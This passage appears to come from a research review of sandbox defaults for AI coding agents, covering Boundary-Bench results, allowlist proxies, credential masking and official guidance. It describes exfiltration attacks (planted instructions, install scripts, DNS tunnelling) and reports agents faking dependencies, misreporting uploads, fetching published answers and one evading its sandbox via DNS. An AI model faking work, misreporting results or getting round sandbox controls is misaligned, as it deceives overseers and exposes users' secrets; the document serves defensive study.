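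Settling the remainder would take a larger version of Singh and Srinivasa's study, with a proxy that first checks only host names, then adds checks on the type of request, the account and finally the contents. The attackers would know the rules at every step. They would use plain install scripts as well as planted instructions, because a script runs even when a model would refuse the same instructions, and the tests would cover several models. The researchers would look for the secrets in accounts the attackers control and decode whatever arrived there. The agents would also install packages, open pull requests and upload reports, so that the researchers could measure how much each added check disrupts ordinary work.

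If having the proxy check the account and the type of request stopped leaks without blocking ordinary work, the problem with today's allowlists would be that their rules are too coarse. That would favour NVIDIA's position over Pearl's. If attackers still got secrets out through GitHub, or by encoding them in uploads the user needed, no list of destinations would be enough, and the only dependable protection would be to keep the secrets out of the sandbox.

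## What do strict defaults cost in finished work?

Tighter network and file rules block some legitimate work. Vendors give this as the reason for their looser defaults, as OpenAI does for Codex's broad file access. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as "safe but high-maintenance", because users have to configure each new capability and anything that needs the network or the host breaks the isolation. In a small study by Singh and Srinivasa, a sandbox with no network stopped every attack but also blocked every legitimate upload.

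*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) measured the loss of finished work across a much wider range of tasks. Its tool, Boundary-Bench, adds security restrictions to Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks such as building a compiler, training a text classifier or repairing a Git repository.

### Twelve agents under three policies

The researchers ran twelve pairings of model and harness on every task, three times under each of three policies. Under the open policy, the agent ran as root and could change any file and reach any site. The "non-root" policy made the agent an ordinary user with no way to regain administrator rights, but left the network open. The strictest policy, based on controls published by the US standards agency NIST, also limited connections to 205 domains and made most folders read-only. The agent could still write to its workspace, temporary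 folders and the harness's folders.

Every pairing finished fewer tasks and cost more to run under the strictest policy. Success rates fell by between 7.1 and 18.3 percentage points, and costs rose by between 16.0% and 167.3%. The table gives each pairing's success rate, with the change in cost from the open policy in brackets.

| Model and harness | Open | Non-root | Strictest |
|---|---|---|---|
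| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 83.9% | 72.3% (+11%) | 74.2% (+29%) |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, Codex | 79.0% | 65.2% (+20%) | 63.3% (+23%) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, Codex | 71.9% | 56.6% (+7%) | 53.9% (+16%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 73.4% | 60.3% (+19%) | 55.1% (+21%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Code | 74.9% | 62.9% (+19%) | 63.3% (+33%) |
| Claude Fable 5, Claude Code | 79.0% | 65.9% (0%) | 67.8% (+19%) |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 77.5% | 68.2% (−1%) | 65.2% (+35%) |
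| Kimi K3, Terminus-2 | 72.3% | 60.3% (+30%) | 54.7% (+47%) |
| GLM-5.2, Terminus-2 | 73.4% | 59.6% (+21%) | 55.8% (+31%) |
| Qwen3.7 Max, Terminus-2 | 56.9% | 45.3% (+50%) | 40.4% (+34%) |
| MiniMax M3, Terminus-2 | 59.6% | 46.8% (+81%) | 44.2% (+36%) |
| Grok 4.5, Grok Build | 82.0% | 73.0% (+77%) | 74.9% (+167%) |

The choice of model and harness can matter more than the policy. Grok 4.5 under the strictest policy and Opus 4.8 with no restrictions both finished 74.9% of the tasks for about $123. When the researchers moved GPT-5.6 Luna from Codex to Grok Build under the open policy, its success rate dropped from 71.9% to 34.5%, about twice the largest loss in the table.

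The headline losses include seven tasks that no agent could legitimately complete under the strictest policy. Six required the agent to write to read-only system folders, and one needed a file from Hugging Face, which was not on the allowlist. On the 82 tasks that remained solvable, the losses ranged from 2.4 to 13.5 points.

Some agents also lost credit for correct work. In one task, the agents built a working database program in their own workspace, but the benchmark's test checked for it only among the system's programs. Correcting the test raised the task's success rate from zero to 80.6%. The table's figures come from the original tests, so they slightly overstate the losses.

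### Most of the lost tasks come from removing root

Removing root access lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's score by 15.3 points, and the full policy lowered it by only another 2.7. Averaged over all twelve pairings, scores fell 12.3 points without root and 14.3 points in total under the full policy. In every pairing, removing root accounted for at least two-thirds of the total drop.

Four pairings did slightly better under the full policy than under non-root: GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Grok 4.5. The differences were under two points, within the variation between repeated runs, so they are probably due to chance. Still, they suggest that the network and file rules caused these four agents to fail few additional tasks.

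Losing root matters so much because many tasks involve installing software for the whole system. The six tasks that required writing to system folders were probably impossible under the non-root policy too, since an ordinary user can't normally write there. But they don't explain the whole effect, because average success on the 82 solvable tasks also fell, from 72.5% to 66.9% without root and to 65.1% under the full policy.

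These figures may understate how much the network rules reduce finished work, because the researchers always removed root access before adding those rules. An agent that already can't install a system package loses nothing more when the network rules block the server that supplies it. The benchmark's own solutions provide a rough check. The strictest policy broke 32 of them, not counting those for the impossible tasks, and the researchers wrote replacements that complied with it. Network rules alone broke six of the 32, file or privilege rules alone broke 15, and a combination broke the other 11.

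The network and file rules also affected cost more than success. In five pairings, including Grok 4.5, they raised cost more than removing root did. Opus 5 cost about the same with or without root, but 35% more under the full policy.

Removing root access does little to prevent data theft. An install script running as an ordinary user can still read that user's access tokens and send them out. Boundary-Bench's file rules don't help either, because they restrict writing but not reading.

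Removing root makes it harder for malicious code to alter the system. In Boundary-Bench, it also protects the network rules, because the proxy runs inside the sandbox and an agent with root could switch it off. A vendor can avoid this problem by running the agent in a virtual machine and enforcing the network rules outside it. Docker's sandbox does this and lets the agent use administrator rights inside. A secure default that allows root but restricts the network could therefore avoid much of the measured loss, although Boundary-Bench did not test that combination.

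### A strict policy with 205 open domains

Davidovich and colleagues adapted their allowlist from the default for Claude Code on the web. Even under the strictest policy, an agent could reach GitHub, its API and its gists, as well as GitLab, Bitbucket, npm, PyPI and Anthropic's API. The allowlist also kept the default's wildcards for Amazon's and Google's clouds.

The proxy checked only the domain, so it would have allowed both Lasso's pull request and Rehberger's upload to Anthropic's file storage. The researchers say they measured how much the restrictions reduced finished work and did not measure how well the restrictions protect. Their results therefore don't show how much finished work would be lost by stopping leaks through permitted sites.

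They do give a rough idea of how much finished work would be lost by blocking an attacker's own server, as a sandbox would have to do to stop 0DIN's reverse shell. The loss looks modest, since the network rules alone made only one of the 89 tasks impossible. The official solutions to 36 tasks downloaded something, and only nine of the 30 domains involved were on the allowlist, but agents could usually find the same material, or a substitute, on a permitted site.

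A narrower list would probably leave more work unfinished, because the broad entries made many of those substitutes available. At least five of the researchers' replacement solutions downloaded files from GitHub, and two used Amazon's storage service, one of them to fetch a language model's files after the policy blocked Hugging Face.

All seven used these sites for downloads. A proxy that allowed downloads and refused uploads might keep most of these solutions working while blocking the most direct ways to leak data. Boundary-Bench did not test such a rule, and Git would need an exception.

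### How the agents failed

Agents rarely gave up early. The researchers counted a failed run as a timeout if it used at least 95% of the time allowed, and as an early stop if it was among the shortest tenth of runs on that task. They counted nearly all other failures as wrong solutions. These are the results for the 82 solvable tasks.

| Policy | Success | Timeout | Wrong solution | Early stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
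| Open | 72.5% | 12.0% | 12.8% | 2.4% |
| Non-root | 66.9% | 14.5% | 15.5% | 2.6% |
| Strictest | 65.1% | 16.4% | 15.5% | 2.7% |

Timeouts made up about 59% of the additional failures under the strictest policy, so a longer time limit might prevent some of them, at a higher cost.

To see where the time and money went, the researchers ran GPT-5.6 Luna on two tasks, 100 times each under the open policy and 100 times each under the strictest. Under the strictest policy, the success rate stayed at about 84% for building a compiler but fell from 90% to 29% for training an image classifier. The median cost roughly tripled on both tasks. In nearly all the restricted runs, the agent worked around the blocked step, for example by compiling its own tools from source.

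Most of the losses came from tasks whose usual solution broke under the policy. Success fell from 70.3% to 54.5% on the 32 tasks that needed a replacement solution, and from 73.8% to 71.8% on the 50 whose original solution still worked. The researchers could not distinguish the second drop from noise. A team can therefore estimate the loss for its own project by running the normal setup under the proposed rules before giving the project to an agent.

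Network refusals were the most common kind. Of the 2,051 restricted runs with complete records, 500 had at least one refused connection, and those 500 averaged 10.5 refusals each. Some of these refusals came from package installers retrying automatically.

Better error messages might reduce the waste. Haugland writes that Cursor's agents also kept repeating blocked commands, but recovered much better once the harness began to report which restriction was responsible. Boundary-Bench's agents received only ordinary system errors and had no user to ask for an exception. Its results may therefore overstate the losses in a product that explains its restrictions and lets the agent request exceptions.

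#### Faked dependencies

An agent that can't download a package may write a fake one. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) tested this with small projects that needed a package the agent had no legitimate way to obtain. If the tests passed, the agent must have written a substitute or changed the tests. Two existing setup tools, Repo2Run and SetupX, usually faked the package, and in most of those cases they reported success.

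A rule against faking helped only somewhat. In SetupX, all 16 runs without the rule involved a fake, compared with 15 of 24 with it. The best results came from a simple harness by Matter that combined the rule with a clear way for the agent to stop and report the problem. Neither of the two models tested in it cheated in any of the 16 runs.

Matter's study is a small student project, but *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) found similar behaviour in larger models, including Opus 5. When these agents could not download a dependency, they sometimes forged package records or edited stored copies of packages. The resulting solutions passed in the agent's sandbox but failed when the researchers retested them in a clean container. A strict network rule can therefore lead to work that looks finished but isn't.

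### The cost of asking instead

Vendors can avoid some of these failures by letting the agent ask for permission, but that takes up the user's attention. Anthropic says its sandbox cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use, and Cursor says its sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. Both companies were promoting the feature they measured, and neither announcement explains how the company measured it.

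Zhao (2026), in *Aegis OS*, used logs of 52 real coding sessions, with 28,087 tool calls, to compare how often different approval rules would interrupt an agent. Requiring individual approvals would have interrupted 53.3% of the calls, and a list of approved command prefixes would have reduced this to 28.5%. Zhao's system would have interrupted 1.1%, because it lets the agent work freely on a sandboxed copy of the project and requires approval mainly to copy changes back or contact an unlisted site. Zhao designed the system, so another researcher should repeat the comparison, but the size of the difference suggests that the choice of which actions need approval greatly affects how often work is interrupted.

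#### Evidence on habitual approval

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which shows that they object to some kinds of request.

Stronger evidence comes from an Anthropic experiment in which most paid testers approved a clearly dangerous command. However, the testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than a developer would. Anthropic also published the result to support making auto mode the default.

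For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Of the 107 survey respondents who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People may be reluctant to admit carelessness, so the survey may understate it.

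Some interviewees also paid less attention to prompts when the agent was in a controlled environment. That is reasonable for actions that stay inside a sandbox, but a request to leave the sandbox needs more attention.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users more often turn on automatic approval but also more often interrupt the agent. Interrupting can stop an agent that has gone off course, but it usually comes too late to stop an install script, which may finish within seconds.

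*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically. In 31, the prompt gave too little information even for a careful reader, usually because it showed a command without its effect on files. A request to run setup.py or install a package, for example, looks routine but allows any code in the file or package to run.

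Letting users set permission rules in advance may reduce approval prompts but weaken protection. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. Standing rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but participants who used them blocked unrequested actions at a rate 20 percentage points lower than participants who judged every action separately.

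Most of the standing rules told the system to ask, so users still had to decide. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead under these rules, participants had approved 133. Yan's study shows that moving decisions into settings gives little protection if most of the settings postpone them. The participants weren't developers and the tasks involved no malicious packages, so the study can't show how often a developer would approve a bad installation.

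### Testing the network rules alone

Boundary-Bench cannot show how much a strict network default reduces finished work, because none of its policies changes only the network rules. A benchmark that could show this would keep root access and file rules the same and use tasks that require packages not already in the sandbox. It would compare an open network with a broad allowlist, download-only registries, a private registry, and no network after setup.

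Islo Labs' *reward-hack-bench* varies the network rules, but it has only eight tasks. It tests whether agents look up published answers, and with an open network, Claude Opus 4.7 did so in every trial. The right network policy prevented this without hurting honest work, but the benchmark provides little evidence about installing new packages.

A new benchmark would also have to keep agents from finding its answers online. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) found that DeepSeek and Qwen agents with network access fetched the published fix in 312 of 439 trials. They passed 96% of the scored trials in which they fetched it, compared with 71% of those in which they never used the network. Terminal-Bench now gives no credit on its leaderboard for solutions found on the internet. A benchmark that does give credit for them will exaggerate how much closing the network reduces the work agents can finish.

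The same experiment should count approval prompts and rebuild each finished project in a clean container. Otherwise, a strict rule could seem to have little effect on how much work gets finished only because users kept granting exceptions or agents faked the packages they could not download.

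## What a secure default configuration has to cover

In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder proposed that a program should start with no access and gain only the permissions it needs. Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues argue in *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) that coding agents usually do the opposite. A newly installed agent can access the user's files, credentials and network connection, and it then reads text written by strangers. A secure default has to follow Saltzer and Schroeder's rule while still letting the agent install packages and run tests.

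### NVIDIA's nine controls

In January 2026, NVIDIA's AI red team, which looks for weaknesses in AI systems by attacking them, published a list of controls for coding agents. It calls three of them mandatory:

- block network connections except to known-good destinations
- block writes outside the project folder
- block writes to the agent's configuration files, wherever they are

It recommends six more:

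- block reads outside the project folder
- put the whole editor and everything it starts inside the sandbox
- give the sandbox its own kernel by using a virtual machine
- ask the user every time an action would break the isolation rules, and never reuse an earlier approval
- supply only the secrets a task needs, preferably without letting the agent read them
- delete and rebuild the sandbox regularly

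The mandatory controls address the worst attacks that planted instructions can cause. Against a malicious install script, the limits on files and secrets matter just as much. Lasso's pull request went to a permitted host, but the script would have had much less to send if the sandbox had held no real keys.

The list also has gaps. It does not separate installation from the agent's later work or require the harness to stop if the sandbox fails to start. It does not require protected logs or a test of the boundary before each run either.

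NVIDIA sorts actions into four tiers. The organisation using the agent forbids some actions outright, such as access to the most sensitive files, and no user can approve them. The agent may freely read and write in the project, except for configuration files. A few specific exceptions cover known needs, and anything else requires the user's approval each time. NVIDIA opposes saved approvals because a user who once allowed a harmless edit to a startup file would also have allowed a later, malicious one.

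Asking the user about every unexpected connection works only if such connections are rare, because users who see many prompts stop reading them. For an unfamiliar project, the default should therefore refuse most of these connections. Claude Code has a strict allowlist setting that does this, but it is off by default.

### A sandbox that is on and covers everything

*SideKernel* (2026), a paper about a virtual-machine sandbox for macOS, reports anecdotally that most users of coding agents run no sandbox. Codex and Zed enable their sandboxes by default, but Claude Code's local sandbox is still off until the user turns it on.

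The harness must also refuse to run commands when the sandbox fails. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) describe a failure that nobody noticed at first. They were training a model to work as a team of agents, with one exercise being to build a Redis database server from scratch in Rust. One team submitted a "Rust" server that started a Python one. The sandbox should have prevented this, but it had never worked in that environment, and the grading program had silently run submissions as root with access to the whole file system.

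Zarov and colleagues nevertheless decided against making that sandbox compulsory, because an agent could break it on purpose to avoid being graded. That objection has little force on a developer's machine, where an attacker who broke the sandbox would only stop the run. Codex already fails closed. Claude Code has a setting for this, but turning it on makes the program exit on native Windows, where its sandbox does not work. If Anthropic made it the default, those users would have to move to a Linux environment inside Windows or to a container.

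NVIDIA wants the same restrictions applied to the harness's file tools, hooks and local tool servers, which are not covered by a sandbox around shell commands. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), NemoClaw avoids most of these gaps by starting the whole agent inside the sandbox. Docker's product also starts the whole agent inside the sandbox.

This confines startup attacks such as GitSpawn, but not attacks through files that programs on the host open later. NVIDIA says that the overhead of a virtual machine is often modest compared with that of calling the model.

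### Separate permissions for setup and work

Installing packages requires a connection to a package source but rarely requires the user's secrets. Once the packages are installed, the agent can often edit and test the project offline. A run can therefore be split into two phases, as in Codex cloud before its relaunch, with the connection cut after installation. If the model then follows planted instructions, it has no connection for sending data out.

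The setup phase needs its own limits, which were missing in Codex cloud. A safer setup phase has no access to user secrets and can connect only to a package source. Claude Code on the web comes closer to this by default, although its allowlist is much wider than an installation needs.

Changing the allowlist between phases is not enough, because a program started by an install script could keep using a connection it had already opened. Zarov and colleagues' system closes every connection from the setup phase, including those still waiting for a reply, and applies the new rules before the agent's first command. But the program can survive the change and still alter the project or wait for a later session with more access.

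Tests should also run in the offline phase, because some malicious packages, such as the node-ipc releases, run only when a program loads them. Tests that contact outside services will fail unless the user supplies a local substitute.

#### A package source that accepts no uploads

The safest source for setup is a read-only mirror, a server that holds copies of packages and allows only downloads. A malicious script could publish stolen data to npm, but not to the mirror. If the mirror is the only reachable source, instructions in a README can't direct the installer to an attacker's registry. The mirror can also enforce a waiting period and package checks.

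A mirror does not make its packages safe, and some mirrors pass requests on to other servers. Ghosh (2026) warns in *Tracekit Box* that the public proxy for Go packages fetches material on its caller's behalf. Malicious code could request a package whose name contains stolen data, and the proxy could send that name to an outside server. A mirror that serves only packages it already holds avoids this, but somebody has to add each missing package.

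None of the vendors' documented defaults includes such a mirror, but NVIDIA's download-only rule for PyPI in NemoClaw provides part of the protection without a separate server.

### Rules for hosts, paths and request methods

When the agent needs an outside site, the proxy should check more than the site's name. In Avalon-M1's training environments, for example, agents could sometimes find the answer to a coding exercise in the project's Git history. After the researchers removed that history, agents in 24 of 66 sessions on one set of exercises fetched the repository or the proposed fix from GitHub instead. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the others.

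The researchers could not disconnect every environment, because some tasks needed packages or models. They extended their proxy to give each sandbox its own rules for hosts, paths and request methods. The proxy applies specific allow and deny rules first, then ready-made rules for common registries, and refuses everything else. It decrypts the traffic to check paths and methods.

The order of the rules matters. In some exercises, the public source for Go packages also held later versions of the project with the bug fixed. The researchers put rules blocking that project and its copies before the rule allowing Go packages in general, so agents could install other packages but not the fixed versions.

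A rule of this kind could allow npm downloads but block uploads to the same host. For Git, it could allow reads from one named repository but block pushes, because Git uses different paths for the two. That would have blocked Lasso's pull request. It would not stop data hidden in the address of a permitted download, or a GraphQL request like the one that got past Airut.

Avalon-M1's proxy has two features that would make strict rules easier to work with. It returns the reason for each refusal, so a tool fails at once instead of hanging. It also has an audit mode that records what a policy would block without blocking it. A vendor could run this mode on harmless projects to find missing permissions before enforcing the policy. Zarov and colleagues do not measure how well the proxy resists deliberate data theft.

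Most default proxies are coarser, and Claude Code's local one checks only the host.

#### Name lookups

The same policy has to cover DNS. Ghosh cites a September 2026 report by OpenAI in which a research agent in a training sandbox reached an outside chatbot by hiding its traffic in DNS lookups. Ghosh's Tracekit Box, an open-source sandbox, gives its virtual machine no network card, so programs inside it cannot make lookups and instead ask a proxy on the host for a connection.

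The proxy looks up a name that isn't on the allowlist only after someone has approved the connection, because the lookup could carry data to the attacker. It then connects to the address it checked, which prevents the attacker from changing the address between the check and the connection. It always refuses addresses on the host or its private network, even if their names are on an allowlist. Docker's default policy also controls lookups. A user can still defeat these protections by approving an attacker's server.

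### How credential masking works

With credential masking, a command-line tool might use a GitHub token in the following way.

1. The user lists the token and the hosts that may receive it. The real token stays outside the sandbox, and programs inside get a random placeholder.
2. The tool reads the placeholder as if it were the token and puts it in a request to GitHub.
3. The proxy intercepts the request. It presents its own certificate in GitHub's place, which programs in the sandbox trust, and decrypts the message.
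4. The proxy checks that GitHub may receive this token and replaces the placeholder with the real value.
5. The proxy opens a second encrypted connection to GitHub and sends the completed request.

The proxy has to decrypt the traffic because the token travels inside the encrypted part of the request. If a Claude Code user turns on masking without decryption, GitHub receives the placeholder and the login fails, but the real token stays safe. Claude Code's proxy also has to re-sign requests to Amazon's cloud with the real key, because the sender uses the secret to calculate a signature over each request.

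A proxy that replaces the placeholder wherever it appears can still leak the secret. Malicious code could put the placeholder in a public GitHub post, and the proxy would publish the real token. Ghosh's proxy inserts a secret only in one chosen header, the part of a request that normally carries the login. It blocks the placeholder everywhere else in traffic it can read, and removes the real value from replies in case the service sends it back.

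The details of a product's settings matter too. In Claude Code, a masked secret with no hosts specified for it can go to any host on the allowlist. On Linux, masking part of a file depends on a pattern that finds the secret. If the pattern matches nothing, sandboxed commands can read the real file by default. On macOS, Claude Code blocks all access to a masked file, which is safer but prevents tools that need the file from logging in.

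By default, Docker masks credentials supplied through its secret system, and Claude Code on the web masks the user's GitHub token. Claude Code's local sandbox masks only the secrets that the user lists.

Masking protects only the secret. A script can still read source code and other unmasked files, and it can use the placeholder to act as the user on an approved service. An attacker can also use a different credential, as Lasso did with its own GitHub token and Rehberger did with an Anthropic key. The proxy can block this by rejecting credentials it did not issue or insert, as Cowork's and Airut's proxies do. A default configuration should combine this check with masking.

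### Files the sandbox can read and change

Limiting reads to the project keeps SSH keys, browser data and other projects away from a malicious package. Compilers also need some system files, which the sandbox can supply without exposing the user's home folder. NVIDIA suggests allowing any other reads outside the project only while the sandbox starts. Claude Code has an optional setting that blocks sandboxed commands from reading the home folder and other places where users keep files. Docker's virtual machine prevents these reads by default because it contains only the folders that the user shares.

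The project itself may contain secrets. Tracekit Box leaves out common credential files, such as .env and .npmrc, when it copies the project into the virtual machine. It also does not start if it finds the value of a registered secret in any remaining file. The source code is still readable inside the virtual machine, as are any secrets that both checks miss.

The agent should work on a copy rather than in the user's folder. In *Steerability via constraints* (2026), the sandbox can read the user's repository but not write to it, and the agent makes its own clone inside the sandbox. A planted interpreter or Git hook then stays there until someone copies it out.

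Tracekit Box returns the agent's work as a patch, a list of changes to the original files. It checks each file before writing anything to the user's project. Some files require explicit consent:

- build-server workflows
- editor tasks
- Git settings stored in the project
- package-manager settings

This addresses many of the attacks in which a file written inside the sandbox later ran outside it. It cannot identify a harmful edit to ordinary code or to a build file that is not on the list. Docker, by contrast, shares the user's real folder by default.

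Even inside a copied project, sandboxed code should not be able to change the agent's configuration. NVIDIA would require users to edit the configuration file themselves rather than approve changes through the agent. Claude Code and Codex protect some of these files. According to OpenAI's May documentation, Codex protects its project configuration folder only if the folder already exists, which may leave open the gap that Cymulate found.

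#### Settings that come with a repository

A repository should be able to tighten the sandbox but never loosen it. Claude Code's rules for blocking access to credentials already work this way, since any settings file can add a block and no other file can remove it. A secure default would also ignore a repository's attempts to exempt commands from the sandbox. Claude Code ignores them only when the sandbox is compulsory.

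Hooks, local tool servers and changes to the program search path can do harm without loosening any rule. The harness should treat them all as code from the repository, leave them off until the user approves them, and run them only inside the sandbox.

### Disposal, logs and tests

A sandbox reused across tasks can carry malware from one to the next. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) recommends a new sandbox for every session, partly to prevent one user's session from contaminating another's. NVIDIA accepts periodic rebuilding as an alternative, for example weekly for virtual machines. Deleting the sandbox would have ended Lasso's recurring job and discarded its changes to the agent's instructions. Deletion can't recover stolen data or remove a harmful change that the user has already copied out of the sandbox.

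Docker's sandboxes keep their contents across restarts until the user deletes them. Claude Code on the web starts new sessions from a saved setup for about a week. Both save time on repeated installations. A safer way to save time would be to keep downloaded packages on the mirror and reinstall them in a clean sandbox.

The harness should keep its logs where sandboxed code can't read or edit them. Read access is a risk because Lasso's script could learn the network policy from OpenShell's record of connections. Keeping logs outside the sandbox also lets operators check the agent's claims about what it did. In Singh and Srinivasa's tests, the agent reported successful uploads that the proxy had refused.

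Tracekit Box reports each connection and file change to a separate signing program, which the agent cannot reach. If that program stops responding, Tracekit Box blocks further actions. Anybody with the exported record can check whether someone has altered it. Ghosh points out that an intact record doesn't prove that the work was harmless. The record also doesn't list every program that ran inside the virtual machine or show what an encrypted connection carried.

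#### Testing the boundary before each run

A sandbox may not work even when it is turned on in the settings, so Davidovich and colleagues ran three kinds of tests before each trial in Boundary-Bench. They tried forbidden actions directly. They also tried to get around the rules, for example by starting another program or connecting to a numerical address instead of a name. Finally, they checked that permitted actions still worked. If a required test failed, they discarded that sandbox and started another.

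Such tests would have shown that the sandbox in Avalon-M1 never started. They would also catch a missing Linux component in Claude Code, or a faulty setting that allows all traffic instead of blocking it. They cannot catch a flaw that no test covers, such as the one that let a specially formed host name get past Claude Code's proxy.

Claude Code and Codex let users test their sandboxes, but neither vendor's documentation describes an automatic test before every session. Users can also test the wrong thing, because in Claude Code a command the user types at the shell prompt usually runs outside the sandbox. To test the sandbox, the user has to ask Claude to run the command. An automatic test would avoid that mistake and need not take long. Tracekit Box's main test of 13 checks took 28.5 seconds on a build server, including downloading the system image and starting the virtual machine.

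### A default policy for an unfamiliar project

Suppose a user asks an agent to clone a public repository, install its dependencies and run its tests. The agent doesn't need personal files or a GitHub login to do this. A default policy for this task could work as follows.

1. The harness starts in a new virtual machine with none of the user's files or secrets. The boundary tests run first, and the session stops if one fails.
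2. The proxy lets Git read the named repository and refuses pushes and all other GitHub requests.
3. The installer can reach only a read-only mirror that delays new releases and serves only packages it already holds. Install scripts stay off unless the user has approved them. An approval inside the repository does not count.
4. The harness closes all setup connections and removes access to GitHub and the mirror. Only the connection to the model stays open, and it accepts only prompts sent with this session's own token.
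5. The agent runs the tests.
6. The harness returns the results and any patch, asks the user to review sensitive files, saves the logs outside and deletes the machine.

The table compares this policy with the attacks described so far. "Stopped" means the attack would fail at its main goal if the controls worked as designed. Nobody has tested this exact combination.

| Attack | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
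| README that adds an untrusted package index | Stopped | The installer can reach only the mirror |
| Install script that contacts an attacker's server, as in the Jscrambler release | Stopped | The proxy refuses the server, and the machine holds no user secrets |
| Theft through DNS, as in torchtriton and node-ipc | Stopped | Programs in the machine can't make lookups |
| 0DIN's fetched command and reverse shell | Stopped | Both connections fail |
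| Lasso's pull request with the attacker's token | Stopped | Git can only read the named repository |
| Upload to the model vendor with the attacker's key | Stopped | The proxy accepts only this session's token and only prompts |
| Stolen data published as an npm package | Stopped | The mirror accepts no uploads |
| Lasso's recurring job and altered instructions | Reduced | They can affect the current session but disappear with the machine |
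| Hostile hooks, tool servers and Git settings | Reduced | They can run only inside the machine |
| Planted interpreter, editor task or package setting | Reduced | It reaches the host only if the user accepts it |
| Hijacked release of a genuine package, as with LiteLLM | Reduced | The delay helps if somebody detects it in time; otherwise it finds no user secrets but can alter the project |
| Data hidden in the address of a download | Reduced | The mirror's operator may see it, but an outside attacker normally can't |
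| Harmful change to ordinary project code | Still open | The user may accept and run it |
| Unknown flaw in the proxy or virtual machine | Still open | The attacker could get past the boundary |

Much of this protection comes from keeping the user's secrets out of the sandbox. The policy protects less when the project is private, because the source code is worth stealing and the agent may need a login for a private registry. Masking can protect that login, but the proxy should send it only to that registry and only with download requests.

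The policy will also fail on some ordinary projects. A dependency may be missing from the mirror, or a test may need a database on the internet. If the agent later needs another package, the harness should restart from a clean setup phase instead of reopening the network on a machine that has already run the tests. Restarting takes longer, and the user will sometimes have to approve an extra host.

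Opening a pull request should not require giving the agent write access to GitHub. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (2026) proposes a gateway that the agent connects to instead of the real Git server. The gateway receives the agent's changes and passes them on later, so a person or program outside the sandbox could review them first.

### What official guidance asks for

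Government guidance supports many of these controls but leaves most of the details to the organisation using the agent. On May 1, the US cybersecurity agency CISA announced joint guidance with agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK (CISA, 2026). The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), recommends never giving agents broad or unrestricted access and using them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Using an agent to set up strangers' code on a laptop that holds company credentials would not follow these recommendations.

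The guidance also warns against checking permission only when a system starts, because an attacker may exploit an approval that no longer applies. This supports both NVIDIA's objection to saved approvals and setting new network rules for each phase. Because the guidance covers all kinds of agents, including those that approve purchases or answer customers, it is less specific than a policy for installing packages.

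The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) came closer to such a policy in interim advice on August 20, 2026. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the agency wants agents always to run in a sandbox, with the network closed by default where possible. It recommends short-lived credentials, proxies that insert them without showing them to the agent, and logs that nobody can alter. It also tells organisations to check their configurations regularly and be able to cut off an agent's network and model connections at once.

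The NCSC ranks network restrictions on a four-level scale. At the lowest level, access is unrestricted. At the highest, there is no outside network and the model runs locally. The policy for an unfamiliar project would not reach the highest level because it uses an outside model. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* says that formal guidance will eventually replace this advice. It also points to an agentic AI security maturity framework from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance.

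The US standards agency NIST already has general controls for limiting network access and privileges, which Boundary-Bench used to design its strictest policy. NIST plans to adapt its control catalogue to AI, with separate versions for single agents and groups of agents (Campus Technology, *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems*, 2025). Vaughan wrote in June that NIST expected to publish the agent versions between late 2026 and 2027 (*The NIST AI Agent Standards Initiative*, 2026). NIST also asked for comments on agent security, and the main themes of the replies included minimal privileges and sandboxing (Technology Policy Institute, *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026*, 2026).

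### Who should set the defaults

Vendors currently assign some of the responsibility to users. Anthropic tells Claude Code users that they are responsible for allowing only trusted domains. NVIDIA says an agent's provider is responsible for managing the sandbox's lifetime, while organisations should set policies for it. The NCSC tells organisations not to rely only on safeguards built into the model or agent framework.

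The boundary between a vendor's flaw and a user's choice is often unclear. A study by Alex Plaskett of the security company NCC Group, reported by IT Brief New Zealand, found that protections vary widely between products. Plaskett notes that an action may be normal in a trusted project but a serious problem before the user has trusted that project. Vendors have rejected several of the reports described earlier on the grounds that the user had trusted the project.

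The vendor is best placed to handle anything that requires knowledge of the product. This includes turning the sandbox on, stopping the agent when the sandbox fails, applying the sandbox to every tool, protecting the agent's configuration and testing the boundary. An ordinary user cannot reliably tell which hidden processes run outside a sandbox, and a developer working alone has no administrator to correct a weak default.

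Vendors can't know every project's private registry or which credentials a company uses. They could also reasonably object that very strict network rules would drive some users to turn the sandbox off. That is a good reason to provide separate presets for installing packages, working offline and publishing changes, but it doesn't justify running without a sandbox or letting every task connect to the same long list of hosts.

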